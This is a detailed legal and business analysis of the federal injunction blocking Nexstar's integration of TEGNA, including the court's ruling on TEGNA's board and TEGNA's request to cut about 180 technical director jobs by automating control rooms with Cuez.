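### What the public record shows about Cuez

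Public accounts of the filings refer to "initiatives" and "cost reductions" but don't identify them. The states' appeal brief describes the request as one to eliminate TEGNA staff but gives no number, job title or station. None of these accounts mentions Cuez, technical directors or control rooms.

The missing details may be in material the public can't see. Nunley cleared the courtroom for part of the April 7 hearing so the companies could discuss confidential business matters. Some of the new material from that session was later filed under seal, according to The Desk.

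Control-room automation was plausibly one of the initiatives. TEGNA had started cutting directors in at least five markets by November 2024, well before it agreed to the sale, and a plan to extend those cuts would fit the companies' description. But the companies could have had other savings in mind, such as closing offices or combining sales teams. The timing alone doesn't show that the present plan to cut nearly 180 jobs existed in April.

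### Footnote 26

In footnote 26 of the injunction, Nunley refused to make an exception for the cuts because he found too little proof that TEGNA had approved them before the merger and too little detail about what they involved. He required TEGNA to keep "status quo staffing levels" but left open the possibility that the two sides could agree on a change.

The plaintiffs' draft relied on earlier decisions that define "status quo" as the "last uncontested status" before the dispute began. In a merger case, this is the period before the buyer takes control, so the term here means more than the number of people TEGNA employed on the day of the order. The definition fits the baseline in paragraph 8. Without this definition, a company could close a deal quickly, dismiss people and then ask the court to preserve what was left.

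More specific evidence might have answered the judge's objections. A dated budget or board resolution could have shown that TEGNA approved the cuts as an independent company. A list of positions at each station, with an explanation of who would take over the work, could have shown what the stations would lose. Without that information, Nunley couldn't tell whether TEGNA was asking him to allow a modest reduction or one that would make the company harder to sell.

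The companies had only a few days after the hearing to gather more evidence. But they had raised workforce decisions a week before the hearing, and if TEGNA had formally approved a plan, its lawyers could presumably have found records of it quickly.

Nunley refused to allow the staff cuts, but he was willing to change his orders in other areas. On April 10, while still considering the injunction, he modified the restraining order so that Nexstar could make ordinary debt payments, help pay TEGNA's salaries and expenses, and reappoint officers who had lost their jobs when the deal closed. The injunction also included many of the other changes the companies had asked for.

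Footnote 26 also left open the possibility of staff cuts. Nunley found that the companies hadn't proved their case, so TEGNA could try again with better evidence. The footnote also mentioned an agreed change, so TEGNA could instead seek consent from the states and DirecTV. These plaintiffs had already accepted several changes on finance and governance, but layoffs would be harder for them to accept because they had warned the judge that the merger would lead to job losses.

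### Lost savings and the bond

More broadly, the companies objected that the injunction would cost them money even if they eventually won. In a filing described in TV Technology's *Nexstar Defends Tegna Deal in Calif. Court Filing*, they said that keeping TEGNA separate would prevent Nexstar from combining systems, standardizing policies and retaining key employees, and would delay the savings Nexstar expected from the purchase.

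Federal courts normally require plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction to post a bond. If the order later proves wrong, the bond compensates the company that had to obey it, which usually can't recover more than the bond amount. Nexstar estimated its potential losses at $150 million and asked the court to make the states and DirecTV post a bond for that amount. Nunley set it at $10,000.

The small bond leaves Nexstar with nearly all the financial risk of waiting for the trial. A $150 million bond would have put much of that risk on the plaintiffs and could have discouraged them from seeking the order. Nexstar was also partly responsible for its position, because it completed the purchase the day after the plaintiffs sued to stop it. The states made this argument in their appeal brief, saying the burdens on the companies resulted from the companies' own decision to close the deal.

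The $150 million estimate covers Nexstar's losses from not being able to integrate TEGNA, not TEGNA's losses from keeping employees it had planned to dismiss. Nexstar raised the latter complaint separately in May, when it asked the appeals court to hear its case quickly. According to Reuters' *Nexstar says it is losing millions as it seeks quick review* (2026), Nexstar said TEGNA couldn't make cost reductions TEGNA itself had judged necessary. Nexstar also said the delay had already cost tens of millions of dollars it could never recover.

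Those two complaints need different remedies. Letting Nexstar integrate TEGNA would defeat the purpose of the injunction, but staff cuts that TEGNA makes on its own would not necessarily do so, if the company can show that it decided on them independently and that its stations would remain as competitive as before.

### TEGNA in the weeks around the injunction

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union whose members include media workers, welcomed the injunction as a first step in protecting local journalism from "corporate greed". Its statement focused on media consolidation and the federal limit on station ownership. It didn't mention automation or the staffing clause, which gave many station employees more immediate protection than anything else in the order.

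In NPR's *2 local TV giants merged. Then a court stepped in* (2026), published three days before the injunction, several TEGNA journalists said their colleagues expected mass layoffs. The article also reported that TEGNA stations were told the day after the purchase to show Nexstar's logo at the end of their newscasts, and had to remove it once the judge intervened. NPR couldn't establish who was running TEGNA by then, and Nexstar wouldn't say.

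The confusion continued after the injunction. On May 8, Bloomberg Law's *Nexstar Merger Fight Leaves Largest US TV Station Owner in Limbo* (2026) reported that TEGNA had paused business plans and staffing decisions. Managers said they weren't sure what they were supposed to do, and other employees said they didn't know who was in charge.

Under paragraphs 2 and 4 of Nunley's injunction, TEGNA's managers were supposed to keep making staffing decisions, as long as they respected the minimum in paragraph 8. But many of the company's senior executives had lost their jobs when the deal closed, and someone had to appoint and oversee their successors. Nexstar's choice of directors for TEGNA's board brought the two sides back to court that summer. In August, Nunley found that Nexstar had violated the injunction, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Secures Victory with Nexstar/Tegna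 Motion* (2026) announced.

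## The August 2026 ruling on TEGNA's board and the appeal

TEGNA's board of directors appoints the company's senior officers and approves its budget, so it can advance or stop a plan to automate control rooms. For five months after the purchase, every member of the board was a current or former Nexstar executive. Nunley's August ruling ended this arrangement, and TEGNA had a new board by the end of the month.

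### How Nexstar filled the board

Before the purchase, TEGNA's board had nine independent directors and the company's chief executive. On March 20, the day the plaintiffs asked for a restraining order, TEGNA announced in a securities filing that it had three directors: Sook; Lee Ann Gliha, Nexstar's chief financial officer; and Rachel Morgan, then Nexstar's general counsel.

The plaintiffs began asking questions after Sook described the arrangement to investors on May 7. He said that TEGNA's board, "comprised of Nexstar executives", would have to approve financial transactions above a certain size, and that the courts had approved this. The plaintiffs wrote to the companies on May 22. According to the motion that the California Department of Justice and the other plaintiffs later filed, they waited three weeks for the directors' names. By then the board had five directors: Sook, Gliha, Nexstar's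 president Michael Biard, its new general counsel Elizabeth Ryder, and Timothy Busch, a former president of Nexstar's broadcasting business who had since consulted for Nexstar.

The board had already chosen Paolini as TEGNA's chief executive, approved his choices for other senior jobs and revised the 2026 budget. The companies said the revision drew on a forecast from TEGNA's finance staff, but they didn't tell the plaintiffs how much of that forecast the directors had seen. A budget limits spending on payroll and new technology, so Nexstar's executives could have influenced both. No public evidence connects the revision to Cuez, and a budget revised after the merger couldn't have lowered the minimum in the staffing clause.

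On June 26 the companies refused to remove the Nexstar executives. They argued that the injunction barred Nexstar's people from serving as TEGNA's officers but didn't mention directors. They also offered to have the executives recuse themselves from any decision in which the injunction gave Nexstar no role. On July 22 the plaintiffs asked Nunley to settle the question. By then, Indiana, Kansas, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Vermont had joined the original eight states.

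### Why Nunley rejected the companies' reading

Nunley ruled on August 6, four weeks before the scheduled hearing. He gave his reasons in *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2026).

Officers run a company day to day, while directors supervise them. The injunction let Nexstar appoint TEGNA's officers where TEGNA needed them to function, but Nexstar couldn't choose its own employees or anyone who had worked for it in the previous six months. Other parts of the injunction listed "directors" and "officers" separately. The companies argued that Nunley would have mentioned directors in this part too if he had wanted to exclude them.

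Lawyers often read contracts and statutes this way, but here it led to the odd result that Gliha couldn't have become TEGNA's chief financial officer, yet could vote on its budget and help choose its chief executive. Nunley called the argument "entirely disingenuous". He had written "officers" because Nexstar used that word when it asked permission to appoint some, and he had also written in the injunction that Nexstar "must not influence the management" of TEGNA. The companies had weakened their case by arguing that Nexstar should keep a majority on the board so it could "divert course if needed".

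The companies also argued that Sook and Gliha needed board seats because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that makes a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify its financial reports. Nexstar's reports include TEGNA's results. The companies said the two executives also had to make sure TEGNA didn't breach Nexstar's debt agreements. The plaintiffs replied that executives can rely on written certifications from a subsidiary's finance staff. Nunley found that the companies hadn't identified any law requiring a board seat, and noted that their own expert had described a seat only as a way to carry out this oversight. The argument also did little to explain why Biard, Ryder and Busch were on the board.

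Nunley excluded all five directors, so he didn't need to rule on the recusal offer. The offer would have worked poorly for a vote on the Cuez plan. Because the injunction gave Nexstar no say over TEGNA's staffing, the four current executives would have had to recuse themselves, leaving Busch to decide alone whether to eliminate nearly 180 jobs.

Nunley was angriest that nobody had told him about the board appointments. The companies hadn't mentioned them when they opposed the restraining order, when they asked him to modify it, or at the April hearing, where he had invited them to come back if they needed more authority over TEGNA. He called their conduct "brazen" and found that they had broken a professional rule on candor toward the court. A March securities filing had made the appointments public, but that didn't excuse the companies from telling the judge. Their failure to tell him also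 made it harder to defend Sook's statement that the courts had approved the arrangement.

### The special master and the new board

The plaintiffs had asked Nunley to exclude current and recent Nexstar personnel from TEGNA's board. He went further and barred all current and former officers, employees, directors and consultants, however long ago they left. Nexstar must ask the court before it appoints anyone else with a material relationship to the company. Nunley didn't fine the companies or hold them in contempt, but his explicit rule made a contempt finding more likely if they break it again. A Nexstar spokesperson said the company would comply, according to The Desk's *Judge says Nexstar can't appoint its executives to TEGNA's Board of Directors* (2026).

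Nunley also told the companies to send the plaintiffs documents every month until final judgment, including the minutes of TEGNA's board meetings, the financial and operational reports its directors receive, and any material changes to its budgets, forecasts or strategic plans. A decision to automate control rooms across the company would almost certainly appear in these documents, so the states and DirecTV may have known about the job cuts well before the public did.

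The judge also wanted someone outside the two companies to monitor them, so he told the parties to propose a special master, a person whom a judge appoints to handle part of a case, or to agree on another way of monitoring compliance. The plaintiffs had suggested a special master in early July but dropped the idea because they thought the companies would use the negotiations to stall. The companies had objected to having a special master monitor compliance, but in their response to the plaintiffs' motion they asked for one to oversee compliance reporting.

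On August 20 the two sides jointly recommended Charles J. Stevens as special master, although they still disagreed about some terms. Nunley had appointed him by August 28, when MLex published *Nexstar, Tegna get special master to review compliance with preliminary US injunction* (2026). Stevens monitors compliance, manages disputes over related evidence and reports to the judge every month, according to Daily Journal's *Judge appoints special master to police Nexstar-Tegna injunction* (2026).

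The staffing clause is part of the injunction, so Stevens can presumably examine job cuts and the Cuez rollout. News coverage doesn't appear to have reported anything he has told Nunley about either. Still, Stevens answers to the court, so his work could help Nunley assess TEGNA's request. In April, Nunley had to rely largely on what the companies and their opponents told him about staffing.

TEGNA's new board took office on August 24. Nexstar and TEGNA's *Defendants' Second Status Report on Actions to Ensure Compliance* (2026) describes its three voting members. Paolini spent more than a decade running FOX's two stations in Washington and later led advertising sales for all of FOX's stations. Eugene Davis runs a consulting firm and has been a director of several other station owners, including Media General, whose board he left more than five years before Nexstar bought the company in 2017.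 Bruce Levy was an investment banker specializing in media and telecommunications until he retired in 2025. TEGNA's general counsel, Marc Sher, attends as secretary and has no vote.

None of the four has worked for Nexstar, but the company was involved in choosing them. Gliha, the last director left from the old board, formally appointed all four and then resigned. Some involvement by Nexstar was hard to avoid because it owns TEGNA, and an owner normally picks its subsidiary's directors. Paolini also got his job as chief executive from the old board, whose decisions Nunley didn't cancel. But Davis and Levy can outvote him, and they have less reason than Nexstar's executives to favor cuts that would benefit Nexstar.

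If this board approved an automation plan, TEGNA could more credibly call the plan its own. That would help show that Nexstar had not broken the rule against making staffing decisions at TEGNA. But the board's approval wouldn't satisfy the staffing clause, which protects the same jobs no matter who decides to cut them.

### Nexstar's case for a narrower injunction

Nexstar appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-2490) on April 21, four days after Nunley issued the injunction. If Nexstar wins, TEGNA may no longer need permission to cut jobs at many of its stations.

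In its *Opening Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2026), filed on May 20, Nexstar asks the appeals court to narrow the injunction rather than remove it altogether, and proposes two versions. The first would cover only retransmission negotiations and local news in the 31 overlap markets. The second would keep TEGNA's Big Four stations in those markets separate and let Nexstar absorb the rest of the company.

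Nexstar argues that a judge may not order more than is necessary to remedy the harm that the plaintiffs allege. It cites *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited injunctions to what would give the plaintiffs in a case complete relief. Nexstar says the plaintiffs allege harm in only 31 of the country's 210 local television markets, and only 11 of those were in the eight states that had sued by then.

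Nexstar also argues that the injunction is damaging TEGNA by driving away important employees and blocking "critical technological upgrades". Those upgrades might not include Cuez, which TEGNA was already installing on its own. Nexstar adds that it has no reason to harm a company it paid billions for, because it wants TEGNA to be valuable whether it keeps the stations or has to sell them.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because if Nexstar has to sell TEGNA, a healthy TEGNA would bring a higher price but would also be a stronger competitor. In Portland, for example, Nexstar's KOIN would benefit if KGW's new owner had to spend its first year rebuilding the station. The higher price might still matter more to Nexstar, but a seller with no other stations in the city wouldn't have this conflict.

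### The plaintiffs' case for covering the whole company

In its June brief for the states, the California Department of Justice pointed out that Nexstar was appealing how much of TEGNA the injunction should cover, not whether the merger was probably illegal or whether some kind of injunction was justified. Appeals courts give trial judges considerable discretion on such questions, and the states say Nunley stayed well within his.

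The states also object on practical grounds that 31 stations taken out of a larger company might not be able to compete. TEGNA's stations negotiate with distributors as a group and rely on a common headquarters. The states ask who would manage the separated stations until the trial, and whether one buyer would want all of them or the court would have to split them up. They say it was Nexstar's job to answer these questions and that it barely tried. DirecTV also told the appeals court that only a full block would preserve competition, as Koenig reported in *DirecTV, AGs Tell 9th Circ. Not To Curb Nexstar-Tegna Block* (2026).

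After the August ruling, DirecTV raised the dispute over TEGNA's board with the appeals court, according to Law360's *DirecTV Says Tegna Board Issue Proves Injunction Is Needed*. The dispute supports the plaintiffs' practical argument. If Nexstar's executives ended up governing TEGNA under an order to keep the whole company separate, an order that let them run half of it would be even harder to enforce. But it has little bearing on Nexstar's legal argument, because a company's poor compliance with an order doesn't show that the order had the right scope.

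Nexstar also wants the appeals court to rule that the states have no right to bring the case. It says any harm to their residents is too indirect, and that DirecTV and other distributors can sue for themselves. The states reply that protecting residents from higher prices and worse local news is a classic reason for a state to sue. If Nexstar won on this point alone, DirecTV's lawsuit would keep the injunction in place. TEGNA's employees could still lose some protection, because DirecTV is mainly concerned with the price of carrying stations and might agree to job cuts that the states would oppose.

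### What a narrower order would mean for staff

Under Nexstar's second proposal, the injunction would cover the 31 Big Four stations in the overlap markets and exclude TEGNA's other 33. Most of those would be in the 20 markets where the two companies' Big Four stations don't overlap. At the excluded stations, TEGNA could replace technical directors with Cuez without asking Nunley. Nexstar could also take over hiring and firing there and make deeper cuts than TEGNA had planned.

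TEGNA hasn't said publicly how many of the nearly 180 jobs are at each station. If they were spread evenly, about 90 would be at the 33 stations outside the order. The actual number could be quite different because some stations already use Cuez and large stations tend to have bigger crews.

Technical directors at the other 31 stations would probably keep their protection under the second proposal, but it's less clear whether they would under the first. An order that covered only retransmission negotiations and local news might protect reporters and producers without mentioning control rooms. The plaintiffs could argue that a station can't produce local news without someone to put it on air. TEGNA could reply that Cuez lets a producer do that, so the station would still broadcast the same newscast.

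Whether the jobs outside the overlap markets need protection depends on what Nunley might order after the trial. If he made Nexstar sell only the 31 stations, staffing at the others would matter little to the buyer. If he made it sell all of TEGNA, the buyer would also get about 30 stations that Nexstar had been free to reorganize for months. The plaintiffs want to keep a sale of all of TEGNA possible, which is their best reason for protecting technical directors in cities where the merger doesn't reduce the number of competing owners.

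### The appeal and the trial date in December 2026

*Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that a three-judge panel heard the appeal on November 17. News coverage had reported no decision by early December. The judges could uphold the injunction, narrow it themselves or tell Nunley to write a new one. Until they rule, the whole injunction remains in force, and Nunley can enforce and clarify it.

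The trial is still due to begin on July 6, 2027, and both sides want a jury to hear the case. Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date* reported the early July schedule. Paolini reportedly told staff in Knoxville that Cuez would be in place by the end of March, more than three months before the trial. Unless the appeals court narrows the injunction first, TEGNA needs Nunley's permission to keep to that schedule and cut the technical directors' jobs.

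## The request to modify the injunction

TEGNA's second request for Nunley's permission to cut staff was public by December 2, 2026, about two weeks after the appeals court heard Nexstar's case. It is easier to assess than the April request, at least in outline, because Editor and Publisher identifies the jobs. TEGNA would cut nearly 180 technical director positions and create "some" roles in content production.

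Editor and Publisher presents the request as TEGNA's, whereas Nexstar and TEGNA made the April request together. A request from TEGNA alone would fit the injunction better, because Nexstar has no say over TEGNA's staffing. If Nexstar signed the new motion, the plaintiffs could ask why a company barred from influencing TEGNA's management is arguing for layoffs there. Nexstar has a financial interest either way, since it owns TEGNA and would keep the savings if it won at trial.

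### The size of the cuts

The 180 jobs average about 2.8 per station across TEGNA's 64 stations, or about 3.5 per market across its 51 markets. TEGNA owns more than one station in some cities, and two stations in the same city can share a control room.

An average of 3.5 jobs per market is roughly enough to fill the technical director position all week. Suppose a control room has a morning shift and an evening shift, seven days a week. A full-time employee works five of those 14 shifts, so the station needs 2.8 people to have someone at the switcher for every newscast, plus cover for vacations and illness. The size of the cut therefore suggests that TEGNA wants to remove the job from most of its control rooms rather than trim the crews. The cuts are probably spread unevenly. If the five markets where TEGNA reportedly cut directors in 2024 have none left, the average for the others rises to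 3.9.

The net job loss depends on how many new roles TEGNA creates. If it cut 180 technical director jobs and created 60 content jobs, for example, it would employ 120 fewer people. The word "some" suggests that it plans to create fewer jobs than it cuts.

Even if TEGNA added one new job for each one it cut, that wouldn't necessarily protect the current technical directors. A technical director in Buffalo would gain little from a new job in Phoenix, or from one that requires years of reporting experience. The effect on them depends on where the new jobs are, what they pay, and whether TEGNA offers retraining or severance. Coverage in the first days of December left these points unclear, along with the filing date, the stations involved and the expected savings.

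Without the injunction, TEGNA might not have to give much notice. The federal law on mass layoffs generally requires 60 days' notice only when at least 50 people lose their jobs at one site, far more than TEGNA would likely cut at any one station. Some states have stricter rules.

### Installing Cuez and cutting jobs

TEGNA's request combines a software rollout with job cuts, which the injunction treats differently. TEGNA could probably install Cuez at every station without asking Nunley if it kept all its employees. The company used production automation long before the merger, so replacing one system with another fits paragraph 2's requirement to run TEGNA in the ordinary course. A station that kept its technical director to operate Cuez would also still have the staff that paragraph 8 protects.

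TEGNA has already used the software while the injunction was in force. The KENS producer whom FTVLive wrote about in July was directing newscasts with it less than three months after Nunley issued the order. If KENS dismissed directors after April 17 to make that possible, the plaintiffs could ask whether TEGNA had already violated the staffing clause. TEGNA would have a good answer if the directors had left earlier or moved to other work at the station.

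The job cuts are harder to justify as ordinary course of business. TEGNA was replacing newscast directors in 2024, which supports its case, but those cuts affected a handful of markets, while this decision covers much of the company. Nunley's August ruling on TEGNA's board, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *In re* (2026), offers some guidance on how an independent TEGNA would have made such a decision. It quotes a 2024 shareholder document in which TEGNA said its board helped oversee "multiyear strategic plans, investments and capital allocation". A plan to change how dozens of stations produce their newscasts would probably have gone to that board. TEGNA's argument that it followed its old practices is therefore stronger if the new board members reviewed the Cuez plan in detail.

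Paragraph 4 leaves personnel decisions to TEGNA's own people, so it matters who chose the cuts. If the plan's budget dates from before August 24, when Nexstar executives still controlled the board, the plaintiffs could argue that Nexstar helped make the decision. TEGNA's current directors could reduce that problem by considering the plan afresh.

None of this would satisfy paragraph 8, which applies no matter who decides on the cuts.

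### Whether "staffing" means a total or particular jobs

How much permission TEGNA needs depends partly on what it has to keep at the 2025 or 2026 level. The table below uses a hypothetical station that had 100 employees in 2025, including four technical directors. The station eliminates those four jobs and hires two content producers.

| Meaning of "staffing" | Result at the station | What would satisfy the clause |
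|---|---|---|
| Total number of employees | 98 instead of 100 | Two more hires in any job |
| Number of people in each kind of job | Four fewer in the control room, two more in content | Keeping the four technical directors |
| Total spending on staff | Probably lower, depending on salaries | Spending the difference on other employees |
| Enough people to do the station's work | Depends on how well producers can run the newscasts | Evidence that the station can still operate as before |

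The text gives some support to the first meaning. A staffing "level" usually refers to an amount, and the clause doesn't list any jobs. DirecTV used similar language in April when it asked the court to limit any authority to reduce "the size of TEGNA's workforce", according to Radio & Television Business Report's *With TRO Hearing Tuesday, DirecTV Chimes In On TEGNA Sale*. TEGNA could point out that one of its opponents was then talking about the size of the workforce, not the mix of jobs.

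But if only the headcount mattered, a station could replace all its reporters with advertising salespeople and still comply, even though it could no longer produce the news that a buyer would want. Nunley is unlikely to accept that reading. In August he wrote that an injunction "must be read in light of [its] purpose", and he rejected the companies' argument about directors and officers as "hyper-technical".

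Counting each kind of job separately would be too strict. TEGNA would need permission to replace a departing graphics artist with a web editor, although companies make such changes all the time. The order requires TEGNA to operate in the ordinary course, so it can't have been meant to freeze every job description.

The fourth meaning fits the purpose of the order best. It would let TEGNA change individual jobs but not remove a capability that the stations need. Technical directors would still be a difficult case. TEGNA could argue that the stations keep the capability because a producer can put the newscast on air with Cuez. The plaintiffs could reply that the old control room also had someone free to handle a failed live shot, and that a station without that person has lost part of its operation.

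The meaning of the clause also determines how much the new content jobs help TEGNA's case. If only the total number of jobs matters, each new job reduces the exception TEGNA needs. If the control room has to keep its own staff, TEGNA could hire 180 writers and still need Nunley's permission to dismiss the technical directors.

### What TEGNA has to prove to change the order

A judge can clarify an injunction or modify it. Clarification explains what the order already requires, so the parties know what could put them in contempt. The plaintiffs sought clarification in the dispute over TEGNA's board. Modification changes what the order requires.

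According to Editor and Publisher, TEGNA wants Nunley to modify the injunction, which implies that the company thinks the order as written may block its plan. It could instead have asked him to clarify that "staffing" means the total number of employees, and would then have had to persuade him only that this reading was correct.

Modification is harder to get. In *Sharp v. Weston* (2000), the Ninth Circuit said that a party seeking to change an injunction must show a significant change in facts or law. This rule keeps the losing side from repeating the same arguments until the judge gives in. It is an obstacle for TEGNA because Nunley already refused, in footnote 26, to allow staff cuts.

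Better evidence about the past may not count as a change. If TEGNA now produces a board resolution from early 2025, the plaintiffs could say that it existed in April and the company should have submitted it then. TEGNA could fairly reply that it had little time in April and that Nunley refused the cuts only for lack of proof.

TEGNA could also cite its new board and the special master as reasons to relax the injunction. But it has them because Nexstar violated the injunction, and Nunley may not want to count the correction of a violation in TEGNA's favor.

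The passage of time is probably more useful to TEGNA. The staffing clause refers to levels for 2025 and 2026, but the injunction will last until at least July 2027. An independent company would normally have a new budget by then, and might employ fewer people because its revenue had fallen or its equipment had improved. The longer the case lasts, the less Nunley can infer from the 2025 workforce about what TEGNA would look like without the merger. The plaintiffs can answer that everyone knew in April that the case would take a long time, so the delay isn't a new fact.

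At the April 7 hearing, Nunley also told the companies to seek relief if they needed more authority to ensure TEGNA's "continued operations". That fits a problem such as an unpaid supplier better than it fits Cuez, since TEGNA's stations can already air newscasts with their current staff. Still, TEGNA is now asking for permission, which Nunley criticized the companies in August for not doing before they acted.

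### The limits during the appeal

Nexstar's appeal may also limit Nunley's power to modify the injunction. Once a party appeals, the trial judge normally loses authority over the questions before the higher court, so that two courts don't decide the same thing at once. In his August ruling, Nunley relied on an exception that lets a trial judge enforce and clarify an injunction during an appeal, but he didn't have to decide how far he could modify one.

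Rule 62(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a trial judge to modify an injunction during an appeal on terms that secure the other side's rights. The Ninth Circuit interpreted an earlier version of the rule in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Southwest Marine*, a 2001 case about pollution from a San Diego shipyard. The court said the trial judge may act to preserve the status quo but may not decide the merits again or materially alter the case on appeal. It upheld the changes in that case because they left the main questions on appeal intact.

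TEGNA's request could pass this test. An exception for control-room jobs would not change the main questions before the appeals court, which are the scope of the injunction and whether the states have the right to sue. Nexstar would also still have to keep out of TEGNA's business.

The plaintiffs' better objection is that eliminating nearly 180 positions would change the "status quo staffing levels" that Nunley, in footnote 26, ordered TEGNA to keep. TEGNA could reply that the status quo was an independent company already moving toward automated control rooms. It would need to prove what it had decided before the merger, which the companies failed to do in April.

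If Nunley thinks the appeal prevents him from granting the request, another federal rule, 62.1, lets him say that he would grant it if the appeals court sent the matter back. He could also wait for the appeals court's decision, which might remove some stations from the injunction and make part of the request unnecessary.

### Whether the plan is TEGNA's own

The companies argued in April that TEGNA had planned its cuts before it agreed to the merger. TEGNA could make the same argument about Cuez, and some evidence would support it. TheWrap's *Nexstar Says It Can’t Fully Comply With Tegna Merger’s Temporary Restraining Order* describes a program to reduce costs by $90 million to $100 million, which TEGNA announced in the first half of 2024, more than a year before the merger agreement. The company planned to eliminate positions, consolidate station operations and management, and develop technologies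 such as AI automation.

The 2024 program, which TEGNA announced two years before Nexstar bought it, shows that TEGNA wanted to automate and cut jobs without any encouragement from Nexstar. Given that program and the directors' jobs TEGNA reportedly cut that November, the present plan looks like a continuation of an old policy.

But a general program doesn't prove that TEGNA had approved these cuts. "AI automation" could refer to software for advertising sales or web publishing, and Cuez's control-room functions don't appear to need AI. TEGNA was still advertising for directors in December 2025, four months after it agreed to the sale. Perhaps it needed to fill those jobs until Cuez arrived, or it may have decided only later to remove technical directors across most of the company.

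The staffing clause doesn't require TEGNA to restore any jobs it eliminated in 2024, because they were already gone from its 2025 workforce. But the people it wants to dismiss now presumably still worked there in 2025, so TEGNA also has to explain why it kept them if it had already decided to replace them. A written schedule for introducing Cuez at different stations in 2026 and 2027 would be a convincing explanation.

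Nunley will probably want documents of that kind. In the dispute over TEGNA's board, the companies' main evidence was statements from Nexstar's chief executive and chief financial officer that they needed to be directors. Nunley said he didn't have to credit "self-serving conclusory assertions". A similar statement from Paolini would be even weaker, because he joined TEGNA after the merger and has no firsthand knowledge of what it decided in 2025. Someone who worked on the automation plan at the time would be a better witness.

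TEGNA also needs to account for the months after the purchase. The August ruling cites a Bloomberg report from May that TEGNA's remaining managers had only "limited roles" and that Nexstar had to make decisions directing the stations. If that was accurate, someone at Nexstar may have approved parts of the rollout in the spring. Nexstar could also have expanded a plan that TEGNA began. If, for example, TEGNA had planned to cut 100 technical director jobs before the merger and the number later rose to nearly 180, the original decision would justify only the first 100 cuts.

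Even if TEGNA fully proved that it planned the cuts by itself, that would answer only part of the plaintiffs' case, because the staffing clause covers such cuts too. TEGNA has to persuade Nunley that this protection is no longer useful.

### Whether a freeze makes TEGNA weaker

The injunction is meant to preserve competition, and it requires Nexstar to maintain TEGNA as an "economically viable, and active competitor". But it could make TEGNA less competitive if it made the company inefficient. If rival stations automate and spend the savings on reporters or better equipment while TEGNA keeps paying for older control rooms, TEGNA's newscasts could fall behind.

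Nexstar's complaint about lost savings, which TV Technology's *Nexstar to 9th Circuit* also covered, is mostly that it cannot combine the two companies. TEGNA's savings from Cuez would be separate and probably much smaller.

If each technical director costs TEGNA roughly $70,000 a year in pay and benefits, eliminating 180 jobs would save about $12.6 million a year before the cost of the software. If TEGNA hired 60 content producers at the same cost, the saving would fall to about $8.4 million. The 2024 program was worth roughly ten times as much. The real figures could differ considerably, but the savings from Cuez alone would probably not determine whether a company that Nexstar bought for $6.2 billion can survive until a trial.

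The delay would also be limited. If TEGNA could finish the rollout by the end of March 2027, as Paolini reportedly told staff in Knoxville, it would have about 14 weeks of full savings before the trial begins on July 6. At $12.6 million a year, that is about $3.4 million. A verdict and any appeal could take much longer, so the cost of waiting might be several times higher. TEGNA could recover very little of it even if Nexstar won, because the plaintiffs' bond is only $10,000.

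TEGNA could modernize without cutting jobs, although the argument also assumes it can't. It could install Cuez now and move technical directors into field production, editing or training producers on the new system. TEGNA would get more consistent newscasts and extra content staff without the lower payroll, which would be much of what it wants if its main concern were the quality of its newscasts. If it needs the savings to pay for the new content jobs, Nunley would have to decide whether those jobs would help the stations compete more than the technical directors do.

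The benefit to competition is uncertain in the markets at issue in the lawsuit. TEGNA's leverage in negotiating retransmission fees comes from its network programs and local audiences, so a cheaper control room wouldn't directly change what DirecTV pays. More reporting could attract viewers, but only if TEGNA spent the savings from Cuez on it, and it would have no economic barrier to keeping them as profit.

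### What would happen if the plaintiffs won

The plaintiffs' main practical argument will probably be that TEGNA can't easily reverse the cuts. By the trial, most of the affected technical directors could have been gone for months. If the court then ordered Nexstar to sell TEGNA, the buyer would get control rooms that depended on Cuez, along with producers who had learned to run it.

This would be an advantage for a buyer that wanted to automate anyway, since TEGNA would have paid for the installation and dealt with the layoffs. The buyer could also hire technical directors again. The switchers would still be there, and experienced operators might be looking for work if other broadcasters were making similar cuts.

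Rehiring at dozens of stations would take time, though. The buyer would need the right to keep using Cuez while it rehired, because a station without enough switcher operators couldn't turn the software off. Nunley could reduce this risk by making sure TEGNA's software contract would transfer to a buyer.

If Nunley refuses the request and the merger survives, TEGNA loses some savings but can start automating after the trial. If he grants the request and the merger fails, the buyer starts with fewer skilled employees and less choice about how to run its stations. The second loss is harder to measure and may be small if Cuez works well, but it is also harder to undo, which gives Nunley a reason to be cautious.

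### A narrower exception

Nunley could allow only some of the cuts. In April, DirecTV called staffing central to TEGNA's viability as an independent competitor, but it asked for more details and narrow limits on any job cuts rather than a complete ban. That was before the injunction and the dispute over TEGNA's board, so DirecTV may be less open to a compromise now.

The court could let TEGNA leave positions empty when technical directors resign or retire. Nobody would lose a job involuntarily, and TEGNA could use Cuez to cover the missing shifts. But TEGNA wouldn't control where people leave, so one station might lose three technical directors in a month while another lost none.

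Nunley could also approve a trial at a few stations and require TEGNA to keep its crews at the others. The company would have to report technical errors, overtime and the number of newscasts that needed a manual operator. The special master could check the results, which would give Nunley better evidence for deciding on the remaining stations.

A third approach would allow TEGNA to cut a technical director's job only after filling a new content position at the same station. The total workforce would stay the same, and TEGNA could offer the new job to the person losing the old one. This would remove most of the savings, so TEGNA's response would show how much of the plan depends on a smaller payroll.

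A change that the parties agree on, which footnote 26 allowed for, would be the easiest for Nunley to approve. The states may be harder to persuade than DirecTV, because layoffs at in-state stations would be politically awkward for elected attorneys general.

### Responses and a possible decision

News coverage through December 5 doesn't appear to have reported a ruling from Nunley or a response to the new request from the states or DirecTV. It also doesn't appear to have reported a response from two unions that represent broadcast technicians, the CWA (through its broadcasting division, NABET-CWA) and the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers. The CWA supported the injunction in April because it opposed the merger, but that doesn't show how it would respond to a plan that included retraining or generous severance.

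Unions could affect the cuts even if Nunley approves them. Where technical directors have a union, federal labor law generally requires TEGNA to bargain at least over the effects of layoffs, such as severance pay and who leaves first. A station's union contract may also limit which employees can operate the switcher, in which case TEGNA could need the union's agreement before a producer took it over.

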